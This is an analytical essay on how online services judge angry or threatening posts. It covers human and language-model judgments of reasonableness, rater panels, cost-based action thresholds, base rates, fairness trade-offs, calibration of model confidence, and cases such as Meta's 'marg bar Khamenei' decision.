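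A more basic test is whether models agree with people about what is reasonable when they aren't playing anyone. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions, 13 of them from Tobia's experiment. About half of the people gave amounts they considered reasonable, and the rest gave amounts they considered ideal. The models came from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Each answered every question 20 times and had to give a number without any reasoning. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models available now.

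The researchers used three statistical tests, each of which picks up a different kind of disagreement.

The Brown–Forsythe test compares how widely two sets of answers spread around their medians. People's and models' answers differed in spread on 20 of the 25 questions, and in most of those cases the models' answers varied less.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole pattern of people's answers with the whole pattern of model answers. It measures the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of people answering below it and the share of model answers below it. The two patterns differed significantly on 23 questions. For lawyers' hourly fees, the largest gap was 75 percentage points.

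The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half, so 50% means neither group tends to give larger numbers. The estimate differed significantly from 50% on 19 questions. It was 94% for the number of days the government may detain an immigrant before removal.

Sixteen questions showed a difference on all three tests. That sounds like failure, but with more than 200 human answers and usually about 500 model answers per question, even small differences become statistically significant. Only four questions had a gap of 50 points or more on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgments. Some of the medians they report were nevertheless far apart:

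| What is the reasonable amount? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration detention before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on a former employee joining a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

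The researchers write that no median was "wildly divergent", which is hard to accept for detention. The models may have been repeating a legal rule. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and a model trained on the statute could easily produce that number. The models may have done the same on the landlord question, where they almost always answered 24 hours, a notice period that some American states set by law. A person who has never read such a law has to think about what the landlord and the tenant each need.

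The models' answers often varied less than people's, but not on every question. On detention, a typical model answer was 60 days from the models' median, while a typical human answer was eight days from the human median. A service would have to check the spread for each question.

The models' answers in the table favour the government or companies over the people they deal with. Patel and colleagues call this finding preliminary because they did not design the questions to detect such a bias. A bias of this kind would matter a good deal to the tenant if she were complaining about a large letting company and a model were deciding how much delay or rudeness she had to put up with.

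The researchers treated each group's 25 answers as a profile and measured how similar it was to the models' answers. The models' answers were closer to those of men than women, white people than others, people aged 45 and over than younger people, and people with a bachelor's degree than those without. The differences were small. The largest was for education, where a simulated graduate's profile would be closer to the models' than a simulated non-graduate's only about 57 times in 100. The smallest was for gender, at about 53 in 100. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions, so there was little room for the models to match one group better than another. Questions about threats or insults might have divided people more.

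The question closest to the tenant's case was how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone should report them to a supervisor. On this question, none of the three tests found a difference between people and models. That is mildly encouraging for a service that wants a model to help decide when rudeness has gone on long enough. But the question gave no example of a comment, so two people who both answer "three" may have different kinds of comments in mind. None of the 25 questions asked how strong an emotion can reasonably be, so the study cannot show whether a model would judge the tenant's fury as people would.

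### What a simulated jury can check

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether models respond to the same considerations as people, not just whether their numbers agree, by repeating three published experiments with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. A model trained on thousands of legal articles can reproduce what the law says about negligence without judging negligence as ordinary people do. It may also adjust its answers to what the experimenter seems to want. Arbel therefore ran each decision in a separate session with no memory of the others and randomly assigned each session one version of the story, so the model could not make its answer to one version fit its answer to another.

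The first experiment was about negligence. In the original study, which Tobia and colleagues describe, participants read that either 10% or 90% of other people would have taken a precaution, and that the precaution was or was not worth its cost. Their verdicts depended on how many others would have taken the precaution, but not on whether it was worth its cost. Arbel's models also gave more weight to what others would have done than to cost, which is the reverse of the priority in legal textbooks.

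Another experiment tested consent obtained by lying. People think a lie about the essential nature of a deal undermines consent more than a lie about something else that matters to the victim, even when they consider the second lie more important to the victim's decision. The models reproduced this odd pattern. In the last experiment, on contracts, the models, like ordinary consumers, judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. In all three experiments, the models' answers reflected features of lay opinion that they could not have learned from the textbook rule.

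Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and that they exaggerate some effects and understate others. In the tenant's case, a model might correctly predict that the landlord's mockery makes readers more forgiving, but not whether it makes them forgiving enough to leave the post up.

Arbel wants judges to check their intuitions against such simulations, as they do with dictionaries. Leonard v. Pepsico concerned a television advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet in exchange for points from drinks. Judge Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Rane presents the ruling as a success because it protects people from absurd interpretations of their words. Arbel asks how a judge alone in her office could know what the teenagers in the advertisement's audience would think.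 A simulation might have made her less sure. She could still have ruled as she did, but she would have had to explain why she disagreed with the result.

Cost is a large part of Arbel's argument for using language models. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for a single federal survey and prices of up to $60,000 for a mock trial. Few people in a dispute over a deposit could afford either. Posner and Saran tested a model as the judge, but Arbel leaves the decision to a person.

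### A consistent answer to a divided question

An online service cannot convene a panel for every angry message, so an inexpensive baseline from a language model is attractive. The model will apply the same instructions at any hour, and it can list for a caseworker the facts that would change its answer. If a moderator habitually excuses landlords and punishes tenants, comparing the moderator's decisions with the model's may reveal it.

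But a consistent answer may be wrong, or may hide disagreement among people. If a model's answer is almost always "24 hours", a tenant who thinks two days would be fair won't learn from it that many people agree with her. If several services use similar models, she will get the same answer from all of them. Arbel acknowledges that models lean towards majority views and can become outdated as attitudes change. The separate sessions in his experiments also share the same training, so 10,000 sessions are far less varied than 10,000 people.

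Panels of people can have the same faults. A majority vote among five students also produces a single answer with no record of who disagreed, and trained experts often disagree, as clinicians do about suicide risk. The fair comparison is therefore between a model and the labels a service would otherwise have used. A model may well be an improvement on a narrow panel, but it is a poor replacement for a broad one because it loses most of the information the service paid the panel to provide.

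In a proposal for judging AI systems, Rane argues that researchers should make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal, separate from intelligence, and should look at the kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as the number. For example, two models might each agree with a panel on 90% of messages, but one goes wrong only where the panel was split, while the other sometimes treats a quotation from a crime novel as a threat. People could understand and plan for the first model's mistakes, but not the second's. Rane also wants the people a model affects to have a say early in its development, and doubts that a few summary scores can capture what reasonable behaviour is.

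Based on Arbel's results, a service can use models to help find out which facts are likely to matter, test whether a question is confusing, and pick out messages on which people may disagree. It should then ask people how much those facts matter, especially if the answer could lead to someone losing their account or being visited by the police.

### Collecting labels for the tenant's message

For the tenant's post, the forum could start with 20 raters, ten who rent and ten who let property. Both groups have relevant experience, and the post may frighten the landlord. Within each group, the forum should look for a mix of ages, races, sexes and political views, people who are used to the different ways forum members talk, and some people who have received threats. With only 20 raters, the forum can't learn much about the effect of any one of these traits, but it can see whether the post divides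 people.

Each rater should read the message in its thread, as the forum's members would see it. A second panel of 20 should also see the landlord's letter and be told that the tenant needed the deposit for her next flat. The difference between the panels' answers shows how much this context matters. A third panel could read the message with the landlord's and tenant's roles swapped, to check for sympathy with one side. No panel should know what happened afterwards.

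Instead of asking whether the message is "toxic" or "too angry", the forum should put separate questions:

- How serious was what the landlord did, for someone in her position?
- Out of 100 adults of ordinary self-control in that position, how many would post something at least this strong?
- What is the strongest thing such a person ought to post?
- Is this post within the limits of what is reasonable?
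- Would a reasonable person in the landlord's place, knowing what he knows, take it as a threat?

Asking what people would do and what they ought to do distinguishes the average from the ideal. Asking directly what is reasonable then shows where raters place the limit between the two. Raters should also be able to answer "I can't tell" and say what they would need to know, because a forced guess looks the same in the data as a firm opinion.

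This takes 60 people for one message, so the forum cannot do it for every post. It could collect judgments on a few hundred examples of the kinds of message that cause the most trouble, and use them to train its classifier and test any language model it wants to use. It should collect new judgments on some of these examples every year or so, because slang and attitudes change.

The forum should store every answer with the rater's group and the version they read, after removing names and any combination of traits that would identify someone. Suppose eight of the 20 raters who saw only the thread call the post a threat. A majority vote would record it as harmless, but the individual answers might show that seven of the eight are landlords. That would mean most landlords, like the man the post describes, would be frightened by it, while nearly all renters would think the woman was venting. The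 forum could then hide the sentence without treating her as someone who meant to threaten him.

If the split follows no such line, the forum may have to accept that both readings are reasonable. Rane describes an English case from 1864, Raffles v. Wichelhaus, in which two parties agreed on a cargo of cotton from a ship called Peerless, but there were two ships of that name and each party had a different one in mind. The court refused to enforce the contract rather than choose between them. A moderator with an evenly divided panel can likewise decline to punish the tenant and ask her which of the two meanings she intended.

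## Setting the threshold from error costs and base rates

Even with a well-chosen panel, the share of raters who call the tenant's post a threat measures only how people read her words. If eight of 20 do, that doesn't mean there is a 40% chance she will hurt her landlord. Before calling the police, the forum also has to estimate the chance of real danger and decide how high it must be to justify the call.

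### The cost of each mistake

Simple arithmetic gives the threshold once someone has put a cost on each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a message is dangerous, C the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A service that acts makes a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A service that does nothing makes a mistake only if the message is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as saying:

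p > C / (C + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should act when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the two are equally bad, it should act above 50%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and notes that it can be right to act even when danger is unlikely. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine.

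The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset of German loan applicants that came with a table of costs. In the table, turning away a good customer cost the bank 1 and turning away a bad one cost 0, even though the bank lends no money in either case and its cash position is the same. This counts a missed profit as a loss, while the other costs are measured from a different baseline. Elkan recommends measuring every cost from the same baseline, such as the situation before the decision.

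For the forum, C is the extra harm that acting does to a harmless user, and M is the harm that acting would prevent. If a police visit would stop only one attack in four, M is a quarter of the harm of an attack. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) apply the same rule to medical treatment in *The threshold model revisited* and warn against counting one outcome twice. If p is the chance that the tenant will attack her landlord, it already reflects the fact that most angry people calm down, so the forum should not also reduce M for that reason.

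The threshold also depends on the values of the people who set the error costs. If they judged needless intrusion to be twice as bad, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%.

Sometimes acting prevents no harm. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, examines forced psychiatric hospitalisation in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. The researchers compared people who happened to see a stricter doctor with those who saw a more lenient one. In cases where doctors might disagree, hospitalisation raised the share of people charged with a violent crime within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.3%. It raised the share who died by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from 1.1%.

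These results come from one county and do not apply to the clearest emergencies. But if acting makes the feared outcome more likely, no probability of danger is high enough to justify acting. This matters to online services because their alerts can lead to users being hospitalised. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that nearly 500 software alerts in one Florida school district led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years.

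### When real danger is rare

In an invented example, a forum receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Human reviewers then read every flagged message and keep the flag on 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages | Share that are dangerous |
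|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Kept by reviewers | 810 | about 500 | 62% |

The filter flags only 1% of harmless messages, yet 11 of every 12 messages it flags are harmless, because that 1% far outnumbers the dangerous messages.

An 8.3% chance of danger is enough to justify a gentle question if missing a dangerous person is 20 times as bad as asking a needless question. At that rate, if the forum asks everyone the filter flagged whether they are all right, it bothers about 11 harmless people for each dangerous one. Sending the police to all of them would mean 9,990 needless visits. If a needless visit is as bad as a miss, the police should go only where the chance of danger is above 50%. The flags reach that level on average only after review.

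Even if a killing is far more than 11 times as bad as a frightening knock on the door, that alone does not justify a police visit to everyone the filter flags, because most dangerous messages do not lead to a killing and a visit would not prevent every killing. The forum should also compare an immediate visit with reviewing the message first, not with doing nothing. Skipping the review would reach the 90 dangerous people whom the reviewers wrongly clear, but it would add about 9,490 needless visits, or 105 for each of them. That might be acceptable if all 90 were about to kill, but "dangerous messages" is too broad a category for us to expect that.

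Doctors face a similar choice when they can order a test before treating. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) recommends two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. For the forum, human review is the test. A message saying that its author is outside a named person's house with a gun may be above the upper threshold, because waiting for a full review could do more harm than the review would prevent.

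The 62% figure is right only if the filter and the reviewers make independent errors, meaning that a harmless message that fooled the filter is no more likely than any other harmless message to fool a reviewer. This is optimistic, since both see the same capitals and the same word "kill". If reviewers kept 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, 1,998 false flags would remain, and only 29% of the remaining flags would be right. Reviewers are more useful when they can see something the filter could not, such as the landlord's letter.

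A second stage can help. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested detectors for eight risk factors in conversations with AI, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. In a two-stage system, 86% of flags were correct, compared with 80% for a language model judging alone. The two-stage system found slightly fewer of the real cases, 76% instead of 78%.

The percentages in the invented example are also averages. Among the flagged messages, a rant about a parking ticket might have a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a message naming a victim and a time might have a 70% chance. The cost rule requires the probability for the tenant's post given everything the service knows about it, which may differ from the 8.3% average for all flagged messages.

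### How real systems compare

The invented filter is better than many real ones. It is 90 times as likely to flag a dangerous message as a harmless one. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that the comparable ratio was between 6.5 and 9.9. It also calculated how often flags from an algorithm with a ratio of 10 would be right. For suicide within a year in the general population, only 0.1% would be right. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 17% would be right for suicide and 66% for further self-harm. The algorithm is equally good in all three cases, and only the base rate changes. Predicting what someone will do over a year is harder than recognising a threat in a message, but the base rate has the same effect.

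Tests of moderation systems often hide this effect because half of their examples are harmful. In Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), which combines seven safety tests, the most accurate model caught 91% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 19% of benign ones. About 83% of its flags were right on this balanced test, but at the same error rates, fewer than 0.5% would be right on the invented forum. Everyday messages should produce fewer false alarms, since the test includes harmless items designed to look harmful, but a service still cannot infer how reliable its flags will be from a test score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues for weighting failure rates by how common each harm is in real use.

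The base rate can even change which model is best. When no more than 5% of content was harmful and both kinds of error counted equally, the one of Hu's six general-purpose models that made the fewest errors overall missed 54% of harmful items but seldom raised a false alarm. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, models with fewer misses did better.

Figures from actual use are scarce. Lurye reports that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts in ten months as nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. That share of false alarms is much lower than the invented filter's, but some of the remaining alerts may have deserved a teacher's attention without involving any danger. The figures also exclude cases the software missed.

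Reviewers may overlook base rates too, and replacing them with a language model may not help. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, now an old model, neglected base rates about as often as people did. It also cites evidence that both people and models do better with counts than with percentages, so a service could tell its reviewers that "of 10,890 messages flagged like this one, 900 were dangerous".

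### One threshold for different ways of talking

Under a shared threshold, people who express themselves more strongly are wrongly flagged more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harmless messages score 0 on average in a reserved group and 0.5 in an expressive group, and that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of the reserved group's harmless messages and 3.4% of the expressive group's. The half-point difference in averages more than triples the false alarm rate because the threshold is far out on the curve, where a small shift has a large relative effect.

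The forum could raise the expressive group's threshold to 2.83 to bring the group's false alarm rate back to 1%. But it would have to know who belongs to the group, and the higher threshold may leave victims less safe. If dangerous messages average 3.6 in both groups, with the same spread, the filter would catch 78% of those from the expressive group instead of 90%.

Better context would make the scores themselves more accurate. A filter that reads the whole thread, and was trained on ratings from people who talk this way, might give the expressive group's harmless messages lower scores without missing more threats. But the service would have to collect and read more private writing, and sometimes there is no more context to find.

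Comparing each message with the user's own usual score would remove the half-point difference without asking about anyone's background. But it would make habitual threats look normal, and new users would have no baseline.

The forum could also keep the threshold but ask flagged users whether they are all right instead of suspending them. Expressive users would still be interrupted 3.4 times as often, and being asked that every week would soon feel insulting. A question would also do less to stop someone who is dangerous.

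Where better context is available, it is the best of these remedies because it can reduce both kinds of error. Where it is not, a milder response at least limits the harm of a false alarm. Separate thresholds are easiest to justify for different languages, which the forum can identify without asking about anyone's background.

### Why equal errors and equal meaning conflict

Two ideas of fairness, equal error rates and equally reliable flags, can conflict even when a filter handles both ways of talking equally well. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones in each of two groups. If one message in 1,000 is dangerous in the first group and one in 100 in the second, a flag is right 8.3% of the time in the first group and 48% of the time in the second. To make flags equally reliable, the forum would have to be stricter with one group than the other, and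 then the error rates would differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a version of this for scores. Unless two groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, three conditions cannot all hold: a given score means the same in both groups, harmless people have the same average score in both, and dangerous people have the same average score in both.

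*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a service can get around this conflict by keeping the meaning of its scores the same across groups and separately equalising the error rates of the decisions it bases on them. It tests the method on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For the forum, this could mean acting on a 10% risk in one group and ignoring the same risk in the other, which would be hard to explain to a suspended user.

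*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-alarm rates are not unfair in themselves, and that a procedure is fair if it gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it might wrongly affect. This is persuasive where one group really sends more dangerous messages. But it does not justify the filter that gives expressive users higher scores for the way they talk, because that filter overstates how dangerous they are.

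For a referral to the police, it matters more that a risk score means the same thing for every group, since an officer who is told that a risk is 60% needs that figure to be accurate whoever wrote the message. But the service should still count false alarms by group where it can, because a group's recorded base rate may be high only because other users report that group more often.

### Whether a stated 8% means 8%

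The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that, for example, about 8% of the messages scored 8% turn out to be dangerous. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that a score that only ranks cases is not enough for setting a threshold from costs. A filter could rank every message correctly and still give the tenant a score of 70% when her real risk is 1%.

To test calibration, a service sorts labelled messages into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that were dangerous. If the messages in one bin have an average score of 15% and 5% are dangerous, the gap is ten points. The average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin, is called the expected calibration error. When dangerous messages are rare, nearly every message falls into the lowest bin, so the service needs narrow bins around the thresholds it uses. It also needs to label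 a random sample of the messages it did not flag to find dangerous ones it missed.

The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that gives its answer a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

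Models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. When the task was to predict a person's lifespan to within a year, their confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance of being right was 9.6%. On these life-expectancy questions, models that reason before answering had an average calibration error of about four points, compared with 15 for the others. Predicting whether an angry stranger will become violent is also hard, so a service should expect similar overconfidence there until its own tests show otherwise.

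Hu's tests are closer to a moderator's work. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, but temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This simple correction divides the logarithm of a model's odds by one number, chosen to fit labelled examples. Dividing by 4 turns a probability of 99% into 76%. The correction does not change the order of the messages, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. The tests used small models with downloadable weights and single English texts, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models or to long conversations.

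A service must then adjust the probabilities to its own base rate. Elkan shows how to do this when only the mix of dangerous and harmless messages has changed. Suppose a filter calibrated on a half-dangerous test set gives the tenant's message a 90% probability of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where only one message in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. Calibrating on the wrong mix can ruin a filter. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, reports that thresholds fitted to a test set with no safe examples made the classifier flag every safe text as about crime.

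Even a poorly calibrated score can help decide what humans should read first. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the moderation models that were best at telling safe from unsafe messages gave less reliable probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. The estimates had some value as a ranking, since a conjecture the model settled had received a higher estimate than one it did not settle about 71% of the time. In Hu's study, one model's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% when the half of its decisions it was least sure of were set aside.

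A language model's stated confidence is therefore useful for sorting messages, but a service should not use it directly in the cost rule. The service first has to correct it using its own labelled messages and the actual rate of danger on the service.

### A ladder of actions

A service with several possible responses can choose among them according to how likely the danger is and how serious it would be. A high probability of danger does not mean the danger is severe. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared automated ratings of 516 posts from an online suicide forum with a psychiatrist's ratings on four levels of severity. OpenAI's moderation system separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones well, but it put too many posts in the most severe level. A service that treated that level as an emergency would send many people the wrong kind of help.

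The cost ratios in the table are illustrations. OpenAI, for example, describes its condition for telling the police as an imminent and credible risk, without giving a number. In each row, a miss means the harm that the action in that row would have prevented but a milder action would not.

| Action | What has to be likely | Harm if it is a mistake | How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Act above |
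|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | – | Below 1% |
| Show a helpline number | The user needs help | Brief annoyance | 99 times as bad | 1% |
| Ask a gentle question | The user or someone else is in danger | An awkward interruption | 20 times as bad | 4.8% |
| Send to a human reviewer | The user or someone else is in danger | A stranger reads private writing | 12 times as bad | 7.7% |
| Hide a sentence and invite an edit | The recipient would reasonably take it as a threat | Delay and lost replies | 4 times as bad | 20% |
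| Suspend the account | The user is threatening or abusing someone | Lost access to help or to a claim | 1.5 times as bad | 40% |
| Refer to the police after human review | Someone is about to come to serious harm | Officers at the door, perhaps a forced hospital stay | Equally bad | 50% |

The threshold for involving the police is the most open to dispute. If a visit would very probably save a life and nothing milder would, a much lower probability could justify it. If armed officers are likely to make a crisis worse, even 50% may be too low.

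The tenant's post can be high on one row and low on another. If eight of 20 raters in the landlord's position would take her sentence as a threat, there is roughly a 40% chance that he would too, which is enough for the forum to hide the post. The chance that she is about to attack him may still be below 1%, which is far too low to justify sending anyone to her home.

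## Applying the standard to public posts and to anger at the AI itself

A forum can't show every angry post to 20 renters and landlords, but it can have a language model apply the forum's written policy to each post and the surrounding thread. The model's output usually includes any rule the post appears to break, with a short explanation.

The wording of the forum's policy determines how much the model has to decide. If the rule is "Remove any statement that the author could or will kill someone", the tenant's "I could kill him" breaks it whatever she meant, and so does a teenager's post saying the same about a brother who ate his cereal. If the rule is "Remove credible threats of violence", the model has to use its own idea of a credible threat. That idea comes from its training text and from the ratings its developer used to adjust it, so the developer, which may know nothing about the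 forum, partly determines the forum's reference person.

The developer may also restrict what a forum can ask the AI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to build systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It permits content moderation, but not as a pretext for a forbidden purpose. A forum that uses Claude is therefore more likely to comply if it asks whether the tenant's post is a threat than if it asks how angry she is.

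### Detailed rules and a model that uses its own judgment

In 2011 Facebook's hate speech policy was about 50 words long. By the end of 2024 it had grown to 1,600 words, and it still had roughly 1,300 after Facebook's owner, Meta, relaxed its rules in January 2025. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how the policy changed from a loose standard into something much more like a set of rules, as Facebook added definitions, examples of forbidden comparisons and specific exceptions.

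One exception makes room for people who curse at a gender after a romantic break-up. This is an allowance for anger in the style of the 17th-century list of provocations, and it has the same weakness, because heartbreak is on the list and a lost deposit is not. (The tenant would not need it, since landlords are not a protected group. Her problem on Facebook would be the separate rule against threats.)

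As Facebook's written rules became more exact, its enforcement became less exact. Early filters used lists of banned words, so anyone could see why a post had been removed. But they could not distinguish a slur for transgender people from mechanics' slang for a car's transmission, and they missed creative misspellings. Later classifiers learned from examples labelled by people. A language model can read the policy itself and weigh many features of a post at once, including sarcasm and coded language.

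Keydar and colleagues argue that this makes the model behave like a judge applying a standard, even though users have been given rules. They call the result "rules by the millions", a huge number of tiny rules that the model formed in training and nobody wrote down. A user can then follow the published policy carefully and still have a post removed. Training the model on large numbers of rule-abiding examples would make it stricter and more predictable, but the model could also lose the sensitivity to context that made it worth using.

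The study does not measure how often a model departs from the written policy. Its main example is a prompt, adapted from online tutorials, that tells a model to look for hate speech without defining it. A platform can put all its definitions and exceptions in the prompt, which should bring the model closer to the policy. Human reviewers also have discretion, and two of them can read the same 1,300 words differently.

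The study's point about explanations is harder to answer. It says that a model's stated reasons give only the impression of an explanation, since they may not be what produced the decision. The model might tell the tenant that it removed her post for threatening violence, when it would have left the same sentence up in lower case. A moderator can check this by removing the capitals and running the post again. If the decision changes, the forum is penalising her tone under a rule about threats.

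Companies' own figures give little information about such mistakes. Facebook reported in 2020 that AI had proactively found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed, up from 24% in 2017. Because that figure covers only removed posts, it includes any removed by mistake and leaves out hate speech that stayed up. In May 2025 Meta said it was testing language models on its content rules and that they did better than people in some policy areas. It said it was already using them to take posts out of the queue for human review, which means no reviewer sees a threat in that queue if a model wrongly clears it.

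### Dialect and reclaimed words

The best-known evidence of bias in moderation filters dates from 2019, before services used language models in this way. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The classifiers had learned this bias from the raters' labels. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

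A language model should do better in principle, because it has been trained on far more African American English than any panel of raters has read. Keydar and colleagues make two predictions that they don't test. They suggest that a model may recognise a friendly use of a slur by members of the group it targets, even in a phrase the model has never seen. They also warn that it may flag minority users too often while missing harassment phrased in the majority's coded language.

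Tests by other researchers are less encouraging. Rebecca Dorn and colleagues built a dataset from 109 templates in which LGBTQ+ slurs appear without hostility, and in 2024 tested five language models on it. The models tended to label these texts harmful, and they did worst when the text showed signs that its writer belonged to the group the slur targets, which is when the word is most likely to be harmless.

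*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from people inside and outside the groups that comments targeted. It also tested OpenAI's moderation system and its o4-mini model. Both performed poorly, and did worse when the post was part of a conversation. Smaller models trained on the paper's dataset did better than o4-mini. So at least part of the problem was whose ratings the models had learned from, and a more capable model would not automatically fix that.

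All these models are older than the best ones available now, so a forum should test the one it uses. It could ask people who speak a dialect to write harmless angry posts in it, pair each post with a version in standard English, and count the false alarms in each set. The test has to be large because false alarms are rare. If the true rates were 1% and 3.4%, as in the earlier example of reserved and expressive users, 200 pairs would produce about two false alarms in one set and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 pairs, the counts would be about 20 and 68.

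### When "death to" means "down with"

Filters and reviewers can also mistake protest for a threat. In July 2022 someone posted a cartoon in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It showed the beard of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, turning into a fist that gripped a woman in a hijab. The caption included "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei".

Meta removed the post under its rule against violence and incitement. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, the company later reviewed the post again and restored it. Meta still held that the caption broke the rule but applied its "newsworthiness allowance", an exception for rule-breaking posts that the public has an interest in seeing.

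In January 2023, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which decides cases independently, reached the same outcome for a different reason. It found that Iranians often use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei". The New Arab's *Meta's oversight board allows 'Death to Khamenei' Facebook post* quotes its conclusion that this was "a rhetorical, political slogan, not a credible threat". The post had therefore broken no rule and, as JURIST's *Meta restores post about Iran supreme leader* (2023) reported, had not needed the allowance.

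The post was back up either way, but other protesters had a good deal to gain from the Board's reasoning. An allowance helps only people whose posts attract enough attention for Meta to reconsider them, not others who used the same slogan. Also, if Meta files the post as "threat, allowed", a classifier trained on those records will wrongly learn that the slogan is a threat.

The Board used the political situation and the language to work out what the words meant. It did not have to decide whether Iranians were right to be angry at their head of state, or how much anger was justified, which would have been much harder for a moderator to judge.

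The Oversight Board told Meta to let its reviewers know that the slogan was acceptable in the context of protests in Iran, and to publish its criteria for permitting rhetorical threats against heads of state. The guidance on the slogan is easy to add to a language model's instructions, but it covers only one phrase in one country. In a later case, the Board also overturned Meta's removal of a video of a man confronting an Iranian woman for not wearing a hijab, because Meta had again taken a figurative statement for a literal threat.

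Part of this reasoning applies to the tenant. "I could kill him" is also a common exaggeration, and people use renters' forums to complain about landlords. But a supreme leader has bodyguards and is unlikely to feel personally threatened by a Facebook cartoon, while the tenant may know where her landlord lives. The Iranian slogan would also mean something different if someone put a neighbour's name in it and pushed it through his letterbox.

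### The ordinary reasonable person in Australian law

Moderators usually leave their reference person unstated, but Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* specifies one. Under the Act, a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a platform to remove "cyber-abuse material targeted at an Australian adult". An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) sets out the test in section 7. An ordinary reasonable person must both conclude that the poster probably intended to cause serious harm and, when imagined in the target's position, find the post menacing, harassing or offensive.

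eSafety (2024) describes a demanding idea of serious harm. It includes serious distress, but only distress that goes beyond ordinary reactions such as grief, fear or anger. A bad review of a business falls short, and so does a false statement about someone's criminal history. It is also not enough that the target felt seriously harmed.

The leading example is a post on X by Chris Elston, a Canadian activist, about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man. Elston misgendered Cook, linked to a newspaper story about him and suggested that trans people belong in psychiatric wards. The Commissioner ordered the post's removal. On 1 July 2025 the tribunal that hears appeals from such orders set this one aside, in a ruling by its deputy president, O'Donovan (2025). UTS calls the post certainly offensive, but the dispute was largely about whether Elston had meant to cause Cook serious harm.

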